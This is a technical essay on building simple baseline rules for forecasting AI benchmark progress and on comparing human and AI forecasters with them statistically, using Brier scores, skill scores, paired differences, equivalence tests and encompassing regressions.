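| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The always-fast rule beats a constant 50% only when more than 65% of the questions resolve fast, and the always-slow rule only when fewer than 35% do. Between those thresholds, the constant 50% beats both. For a rule that always assigns fast progress a probability *q* above 50%, the break-even share of fast resolutions is halfway between *q* and 50%, so a higher *q* requires a larger share. A rule with *q* at 60% needs more than 55% of the questions to resolve fast, and one with *q* at 95% needs more than 72.5%.

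Only *b* can vary in the formula, so the rule's score depends on how much AI progressed during the period relative to the thresholds that the question writers chose. If the writers in the invented case had set every threshold a few points higher, perhaps only five of the ten benchmarks would have passed. The rule's score would then have been 0.34 instead of 0.16, even though AI progress was the same.

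*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, gives an example of the same effect. Its model forecast whether a word would appear at least once in a given community and year, with a Brier score of 0.067. Words appeared in 90.2% of cases, so always forecasting 90.2% would have scored 0.088. The model's error was about 24% smaller, which is a respectable gain but far less impressive than 0.067 suggests on its own.

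### One bet, made many times

A rule that leans the same way on every question amounts to a single bet on the pace of progress. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for contests in general. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the 2024 election. An entrant in 2023 who assumed one winner and answered every question accordingly had a roughly even chance of an excellent or a terrible score. That entrant was much more likely to finish first than someone who gave honest probabilities.

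AI forecasts have a similar structure if a common cause, such as a new training method, speeds up many benchmarks together. If fast years, with *b* at 0.9, and slow years, with *b* at 0.3, are equally likely, the 80% rule scores 0.10 in a fast year and 0.46 in a slow one, averaging 0.28. A milder rule that always says 60% scores 0.18 and 0.30, averaging 0.24. The milder rule is better over the long run, but the bolder one will look much better to anyone who sees only a fast year.

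Adding more questions from the same year does not help much. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, and say that the forecast dates must vary as well as the outcome dates, because otherwise every test shares the same unresolved uncertainty. This requirement is slow to meet for AI, since each extra period may take a year to arrive.

### Setting the lean without hindsight

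Setting the constant to *b* after the fact improves the score by (*q* − *b*)² over a value *q* chosen in advance. For the 80% rule, the gain is 0.01 if 90% of questions resolve fast and 0.25 if 30% do. The other versions are just as open to hindsight, because someone who knows when the milestones arrived can pick the delay that fits them best.

The cleanest safeguard is to publish the probability before any outcome is known. If the contest is already over, the builder can estimate it from other questions. For example, if 14 of 20 earlier AI questions had resolved on the faster side by the information date, the small-count correction gives 15/22, or 68%. The always-fast rule then becomes a base-rate rule whose reference class is all earlier AI questions.

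The other questions need to come from an earlier period. If *q* were set on five of the ten benchmarks and tested on the other five, it would already reflect how fast progress was in the test year, because both halves cover the same year. Bracher and colleagues used separate periods when they built a simple conflict forecast from a country's recent months. They looked for the best number of months in data from 2014 to 2016 and tested on data from 2017 to 2019. Five months was best in both periods.

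Someone building a baseline can also introduce hindsight through choices that do not look like parameters. One such choice is picking the optimist after the fact, because among many people who published early dates, some will have come close by luck. Another is the range of subjects the rule covers. In the 2022 tournament, AI moved faster than forecasters expected, but green technology moved more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. A rule that always predicts fast progress would have done well in that tournament if it covered only AI, but a version covering all technology would have won on the AI benchmarks and lost on hydrogen. In 2022 it was not obvious which version a sensible builder would have chosen.

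## Extrapolating a benchmark trend

Trend rules and fixed-multiple rules both start from the past rate of progress, which is harder to measure than it sounds. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. For a benchmark, the baseline's builder has to decide which scores to use, what scale to put them on, how far back to start, where the curve must level off and how wide to make the margin of error.

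### Which scores to use

Contest questions usually ask about the best score so far, so the natural series to extrapolate is the sequence of record scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) count a model as part of this frontier if no earlier model scored higher. A line fitted to all models would not track the record, because developers also release small, cheap models that score far below it. The drawback of using only records is that it leaves few data points.

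Scores also depend on how much effort people put into raising them. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A series that switched from the first scaffold to the second would jump by about 29 percentage points even though the model hadn't changed.

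The timing of releases also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four versions of each series. One includes only models that set a record, and another includes the main numbered releases from three large developers. The other two give a value for every day, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. The straight lines keep a burst of releases from looking like sudden progress. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions.

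### Percentages or log-odds

A straight line through percentages treats every point as equally hard to gain. Yet a model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, while one that goes from 50% to 52% has barely changed. The log-odds scale allows for this. For a score *s* between 0 and 1,

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

| Rise in score | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
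| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is close in size to a rise from 10% to 20%. It is much larger than a rise from 10% to 12%, although both are rises of two percentage points. The scale is symmetrical, so cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% counts as much as raising the success rate from 2% to 4%.

A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in percentages. It rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens near 100%. Suppose a benchmark's record was 10% a year ago and is 20% now.

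| Years ahead | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |

Both forecasts use the same two scores, but they give clear and opposite answers to whether the benchmark will pass 50% within two years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-curve over time. This favours extrapolating in log-odds, especially for benchmarks that are still below 20% or already above 80%.

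### How far back to look

A longer window averages out more noise but adapts more slowly if the rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared windows in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using cost data for technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. Forecast errors shrank as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they would if each technology's underlying rate never changed.

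The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models that took different benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Starting from a score of 150, a rule fitted only to the earlier period gives a forecast of 158 a year later, and one fitted only to the later period gives 165. Fitting the rule to data from both periods gives a forecast in between. Someone building a baseline can choose the period to fit by testing several options on earlier data, but tests on data from before a change in the trend won't identify the option that works best after it.

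### Where the curve levels off

An S-curve needs a ceiling, which flawed questions often hold below 100%. For a benchmark with a ceiling *c* and a floor *f*, the score that guessing alone earns, the builder can replace the log-odds with

ln((s − f) / (c − s))

The floor is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. The ceiling matters most when scores are already close to it. Suppose the record score rose from 70% to 80% in the past year. With a ceiling of 100%, the S-curve reaches 87% in one year and 92% in two. With a ceiling of 93%, it reaches 86% and then 89%. The forecasts differ by only one point after one year, but after two years only the first is above 90%.

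Recent scores often cannot show where the ceiling is. Four models in Epoch AI's table set records on the Capabilities Index between September 2024 and April 2025:

- o1-mini, 12 September 2024: 136.6
- o1, 17 December 2024: 142.7
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025: 144.6
- o3, 16 April 2025: 147.1

The table below extrapolates this series from April 2025 using a least-squares straight line and two S-curves. The index has no known ceiling, so the ceilings of both S-curves are guesses.

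| Curve | Forecast for 18 November 2025 | Forecast for 18 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 155.8 | 187 |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 | 154.8 | 176 |
| S-curve, ceiling 160 | 152.1 | 159 |

Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4 in Epoch AI's data. All three forecasts fall inside that range. Seven months of further progress therefore could not settle which curve was right, although by late 2027 the forecasts differ by 28 points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. (Epoch keeps updating the index, so these are not exactly the scores a forecaster would have seen in April 2025.)

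### How wrong the forecast is likely to be

A single number is not enough for a contest that asks for probabilities. The standard way to attach a margin of error is the random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond worked out for technology costs. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost, or the log-odds of a benchmark score. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

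y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks average zero and have variance K². The builder estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times that average, and the variance of its error is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, accounts for the yearly shocks, which add up over time. The second accounts for a slight error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation. A regression line with a fixed margin of error leaves out the accumulating shocks, so its margin is too narrow for distant years.

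In an invented example, a benchmark's record is 50%, which is 0 in log-odds. The record's last five yearly changes in log-odds averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation *K* of 0.3.

| Years ahead | Error variance | Central forecast | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.108 | 65% | 49% to 78% |
| 3 | 0.09 × (3 + 9/5) = 0.432 | 86% | 62% to 96% |

The range also gives a probability for any threshold. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the record passes 75% within a year is about 6%. However, five changes are too few to estimate *K* precisely. Allowing for that with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails, raises the chance to about 10%. The one-year range starts at 49%, but a benchmark record of 50% can't fall, so the builder should cut the range off at 50%.

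Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by taking each past date and forecasting every later year from the five changes before that date. They used the 53 of their 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The cause seems to be that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to the model, using the same setting for all technologies, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones. For example, solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year, with a *K* of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. The chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1% under the plain formula and about 5% under the corrected one.

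Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies favored trend rules, because they kept only those whose cost had clearly fallen over their full history, which nobody could have known at the start. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier trends. If the same is true of AI, forecasts of its fast trends need especially wide error margins.

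### Six rules and their backtest

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Each starts from a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The simplest two fit an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first use a straight line to forecast a general measure of ability, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

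They tried two measures of ability. One, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model's Elo rating rises when it beats highly rated opponents.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then tested each rule on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives each rule's typical error (root mean square) on record-setting models, in percentage points.

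| Route to the score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best rule therefore needed only dates and past scores. This is convenient for anyone building a null model, because developers no longer disclose how much computation most leading models used. The ranking is shaky because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six rules is a no-change rule, so the backtest doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from extrapolation and how much from scores moving little in two months.

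For their real forecasts, the researchers used the route from date through Elo, because almost all leading models had Elo ratings. They chose three benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (which tests cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (which tests machine-learning research). A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals a human expert's. The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecasts also draw on the best results from public leaderboards.

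| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Expected date of a strong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in January 2028 (low) or March 2026 (high) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in June 2027 (low) or December 2026 (high) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for the two levels of effort differ by 33 points in January 2026 and reach 90% nearly two years apart. Anyone who enters these forecasts in a contest has to pick the version that matches the question, which is the high-effort forecast if the question is about the public record.

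Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For an expert-level score on RE-Bench, their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They computed these intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This method accounts for uncertainty about which curve fits the past data but leaves out the future shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula, so even these wide intervals may be too narrow.

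The paper's curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench level off at 100%. That ceiling is probably too high for SWE-bench Verified, which has flawed questions, so the forecasts for it are probably too fast near the top. However, most of the models in the data came from a period when progress depended mainly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers warned that models trained to reason at length before answering could improve faster than they forecast. Because the forecasts have fixed dates and rest on data available by February 2025, they can be compared directly with people's forecasts of the same benchmarks.

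### Linking short-lived benchmarks

Many benchmarks do not last long enough to provide a trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading ones often saturate within two years of release. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate a common scale on which every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

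A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one and model B on both, B's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so A and C can be compared. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of the result.

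On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To forecast a benchmark score, the builder extends this line and puts the resulting capability into the formula. On a hypothetical new benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 2, a model at GPT-5's level would score 33%. A year later the frontier would be at 3.20 and the forecast score would be 60%, even though the benchmark has no past scores.

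The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Several Claude models did better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models so far have scored near zero on them. If so, forecasts for those benchmarks would be too low.

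### Measuring progress in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, built a series that has no ceiling in principle. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR fits an S-curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein.

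Horizons grow exponentially, so they are usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. According to Globaia, the longest horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

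In practice the series has a limit, because it depends on having long enough tasks. METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, and the April 2026 figure was already above that. Having few tasks also makes individual values volatile. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

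### Breaks in the trend

METR's researchers noticed in their data that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. A 17-hour horizon would grow to about 56 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to 136 hours if it doubled every four.

Epoch AI tested for such a break in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves included a straight line, a line with one bend and several curves that steepen continuously. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) and one for all others. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts against the next six months of data, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

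Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On these, the pair of lines forecast best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. The first three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit the training behind reasoning models because a computer can check the answers automatically. The finding may not carry over to other kinds of benchmarks.

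This is better evidence than a bend in a chart, which can appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their break detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. But nobody could have entered the winning curve in a contest in August 2024, because the first reasoning models came out that September.

The break also depends on which developers' models are in the series. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short blog posts, splits the index by developer. The 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after the first break, and Anthropic caught up after the second. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, so a rule that treats the two breaks as successive doublings of the whole field's pace would forecast far too much progress.

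A larger break appeared in 2026 in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A trend rule fitted in January 2026 would have forecast a fall of less than 0.02 over the nine months from February, but the actual fall was about 0.12.

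Whether to continue the new slope depends on its cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The loss figures partly fit this account, since they barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If gw is right, the steep fall is partly a one-off recovery, and a rule that extends it will overshoot. Nine months of data from one company can't rule this out. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself.

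Even a lasting break in the loss trend may not show up in benchmark scores. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A rule based on loss would not have predicted any of that gain, so extrapolating benchmark scores is safer for forecasting questions about benchmarks.

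### Abilities that no system has yet

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation fails for tasks AI systems cannot yet do at all, which he expects to account for most of AI's future economic value. He accepts that it is often the more reliable method for tasks they already do with some competence. His main evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, all of which were prominent by 2025. Someone extrapolating from it would have forecast only better versions of the systems of 2016.

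Erdil adds that when every system does badly on a benchmark, a straight line through the scores can put success decades or centuries away. This is partly due to the scale. If the record rises from 0.5% to 1% in a year, a straight line in percentages takes another 98 years to reach 50%, while a straight line in log-odds takes fewer than seven. But a score of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so when no system has solved any problem, there is nothing to extrapolate. The common capability scale doesn't help much either, because that benchmark's difficulty can't be estimated well on it.

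The best reply is a test that Ho and colleagues designed to make extrapolation look bad. They extrapolated the capability trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models arrived, and their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. Farmer and Lafond likewise found that trends in technology costs sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

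The reply works for horizons of about a year and for benchmarks on which some system already scores above zero, which covers most contest questions. It doesn't answer Erdil's point about the next decade. His own method starts from the computing power and training data that a human brain needs, and he uses it to estimate a 10% or greater chance of human-level AI by 2030. That estimate doesn't predict the score on a particular benchmark next December, so it can't replace the trend rule in a contest.

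New methods have so far tended to speed progress up, which suggests that the plain trend rule is likely to predict too little progress. This is a good reason to include a fixed-multiple rule alongside it.

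## Scoring people and rules on the same questions

A trend rule produces a curve with a margin of error, while people in a contest usually give probabilities or a few percentiles. Comparing these forecasts fairly takes four steps.

1. Give the rule the same information date as the people.
2. Convert the rule's forecast into the form in which the people answered.
3. Score both with the same formula.
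4. Compare the scores question by question, using only questions that both answered.

It is easy to give a rule later data than the people had. Suppose people gave their final answers on 31 March, and a model released on 10 April raised a benchmark's record from 62% to 70%. A trend rule fitted in May would start from a record eight points higher than the one they knew. When a contest stays open for months, people also forecast on different dates. The builder can then run the rule once for each date, or use everyone's forecast as it stood on a single day. If the dates can't be matched exactly, it is safer for the mismatch to work against the conclusion. For example, if the rule beats people despite using older data than they had, the mismatch in dates can't explain their loss.

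The builder uses both the central value and the spread of the rule's forecast to convert it. For yes-or-no questions, the spread gives the chance of passing a threshold, as in the earlier example of a benchmark with a record of 50%. If a contest requires the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the one-year forecast in that example gives 59%, 65% and 69%.

The scoring formula should be proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. For percentiles, the usual choice is the quantile loss, which weights misses above and below the forecast differently. At the 75th percentile, each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.75 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.25. If the forecast is 69%, outcomes of 72% and 60% both give a loss of 2.25.

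Scores on different questions are hard to compare because some questions are harder than others. ForecastBench, the contest for AI forecasting systems, uses superforecasters as its human standard. They answered in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the organisers adjust each score for the estimated difficulty of the questions, and that the comparison depends entirely on models that came in between. A mechanical rule avoids this problem because anyone can later run it on the same questions people answered, using data from the date they answered.

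### The skill score

In another invented contest, a trend rule and a group of people forecast whether each of ten AI benchmarks will pass a threshold. The group's forecasts are the medians of its members' forecasts.

| Question | Rule | People | Passed? | Rule's squared error | People's squared error | People minus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.15 |
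| 2 | 80% | 30% | yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | yes | 0.04 | 0.09 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | yes | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | yes | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 50% | 60% | yes | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 7 | 80% | 40% | no | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| 8 | 60% | 10% | no | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.35 |
| 9 | 40% | 20% | no | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | no | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
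| Average | 63% | 40% | 6 of 10 | 0.179 | 0.170 | −0.009 |

The skill score is the share by which the people's error is smaller than the rule's:

skill score = 1 − (people's error ÷ rule's error)

The skill score here is 1 − 0.170/0.179, or about 5%. A group that ties with the rule scores 0%, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, and a group that does worse than the rule gets a negative score.

A skill score depends heavily on the choice of null model. Bastani and colleagues measured skill against always answering 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Superforecasters, at 0.081, achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and GPT-4.5, at 0.101, achieved 60%. Against a hypothetical rule that scored 0.10, their skill scores would be 19% and −1%.

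The errors should be averaged across questions before the people's error is divided by the rule's. On question 1, the people's error is 16 times the rule's, which gives a skill score of −1,500% for that question alone, and one such score would dominate an average of per-question scores. Even the ratio of averages is unstable with few questions. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, therefore uses the difference between the two scores. The preprint also proves that subtracting a null model's score from everyone's leaves their order unchanged if they all answered the same questions. The comparison can still show that the winner of a contest did no better than the null model.

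### Medians and individuals

A group median has an advantage over an individual, because averaging alone improves accuracy. For the Brier score, the reason is an identity:

average score of the individuals = score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. They score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better by 0.027, the variance of the three forecasts. The gain would be the same if the event had not happened. The median isn't guaranteed to produce such a gain, but it also works well in practice. A group's median can therefore score better than a rule even when most of the group's members score worse than that rule.

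According to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is based on the median of an average of eight forecasts per question. The general public's score is based on the median of about 49. Many of the AI entries are single forecasts, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the results called the comparison a bit unfair.

It is legitimate to compare a rule with individual forecasters or with their group median, as long as the report specifies which. Individual scores show whether a typical member of the group beats the rule, and the median's score shows whether the group's combined forecast does. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, a result that has to be reported separately from the results for group medians. Averaging can improve rules' forecasts too, so a fair comparison for a median might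 be the average of several rules.

### The paired difference

The last column of the table gives one difference per question, and their average is −0.009, slightly in the people's favour. To judge whether that could be luck, the builder needs its standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one set of ten questions to another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for two entrants who answered the same *n* questions, where dᵢ is the difference on question *i* and d̄ is the average difference:

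SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

The standard error here is 0.092. With ten questions, Student's *t* distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from about −0.22 to +0.20. The rule's score is only 0.179, so these data are compatible with people having anywhere from half to double the rule's error. Economists call this kind of test a Diebold–Mariano test, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) sets out a version for probability forecasts under any proper scoring formula.

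Pairing the scores usually narrows the interval, because the same surprises affect both sets of forecasts and their errors partly cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general, since it adds precision without requiring more data. In the table, however, pairing widens the interval, because the people leaned low and the rule leaned high, so each did well where the other did badly. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.084, which is too small. The same thing can happen whenever a cautious group is compared with a bullish rule, and the comparison then needs more questions than usual.

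The usual methods also understate uncertainty when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of AI systems on questions scored right or wrong. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random, were also too narrow. Questions that resolve together are not independent, so the builder should cluster them and adjust the standard error with the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

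### Testing for a tie

Since the interval includes zero, the difference between the people and the rule is not significant, but this doesn't show that they tied. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) stress in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data are too few or too noisy to detect one.

An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. The builder first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses: that the people are worse than the rule by at least the margin, and that they are better by at least that much. If the builder can reject both at the 5% level, the test establishes a tie within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

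Suppose the margin is 0.05, set before the outcomes were known. The 90% interval in the invented contest runs from −0.18 to +0.16. It includes zero and extends far beyond the margin on both sides, so the contest has shown neither a difference nor a tie. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. This can happen in a very large contest, where the data are precise enough to detect an effect too small to matter.

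Lakens also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of confirming a tie when the true difference is zero, it is

n ≈ 8.57 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

The differences in the table have a standard deviation of 0.292, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 requires about 290 independent questions. Few AI forecasting contests have close to that many, so most claims that people and a rule are tied will rest on wide margins or on no equivalence test.

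In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an equivalence test comparing the median forecasts of 12 AI models with those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. They found the two equivalent within a "medium" effect size, which by convention is half a standard deviation of the scores. In the invented contest, that margin would be about 0.09, or half of the rule's Brier score, so two forecasters could count as equivalent despite a large difference in their scores.

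In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relied on tests of difference. Its p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 for the hypothesis that the leading AI systems were exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Failing to detect a difference doesn't establish parity, though the claim is fairly cautious because the institute says "likely" and includes caveats about overlapping intervals.

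### Whether people add anything the rule lacks

Two forecasters can earn the same score with different knowledge. To find out whether the people knew something that the rule missed, the builder can fit the outcomes (1 or 0) to both forecasts at once:

outcome = α + β₁ × (rule's forecast) + β₂ × (people's forecast) + error

Clements and Harvey (2006) develop this test for probabilities in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*. If β₂ is zero, the people's forecasts add nothing useful to the rule's, and the rule is said to encompass them. The usual alternative hypothesis is that β₂ is positive. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, notes that such tests may be preferable to tests of equal accuracy in some settings.

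The constant α helps the test separate insight from a uniform lean towards fast or slow progress. If the people had added 20 percentage points to every forecast, α would change but β₂ would not, so they would get no credit for the shift. An always-fast rule that gives 80% every time merges with the constant, so the comparison with it only tests whether the benchmarks that people rated higher were the ones that passed.

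On the ten invented questions, least squares gives α = −0.26, β₁ = 0.48 and β₂ = 1.38. When the rule gave two benchmarks the same forecast, the one that people forecast 10 points higher had a chance of passing about 14 points higher. The one-sided p-value for β₂ is 0.03.

The people apparently knew something that the rule didn't capture, although the two had almost the same score. The people gave an average of 53% to the benchmarks that passed and 20% to those that fell short, while the rule gave 72% and 50%. But the people's forecasts were 20 points too low on average. Without that bias, their Brier score would have been 0.130 instead of 0.170.

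Ten questions are too few to make this result reliable. The 95% interval for β₂ runs from −0.1 to 2.9, and dropping question 6 raises the p-value to 0.09. The unrestricted regression is also a better choice than the two restricted versions that Clements and Harvey examine, which force the two weights to add up to one or fix the rule's weight at one. All three versions agreed in their calculations for forecasts from fitted models, but they could disagree for forecasts that use information inefficiently, as people's forecasts may well do.

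### A market price as the null model

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where many people's bets or forecasts combine into a price that can be read as a probability. The tournament shows forecasters this price as it stood ten days before their answers are due. Copying the price requires no knowledge of the question, so it is a natural null model. Some AI systems come close to copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Paleka and colleagues warn that claims that an AI system matches human accuracy may be circular when the system has access to human forecasts.

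*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with the price in August 2026. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus averaged the paired differences for each entry and bootstrapped an interval. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The author writes under a pseudonym but published the method and linked the code.

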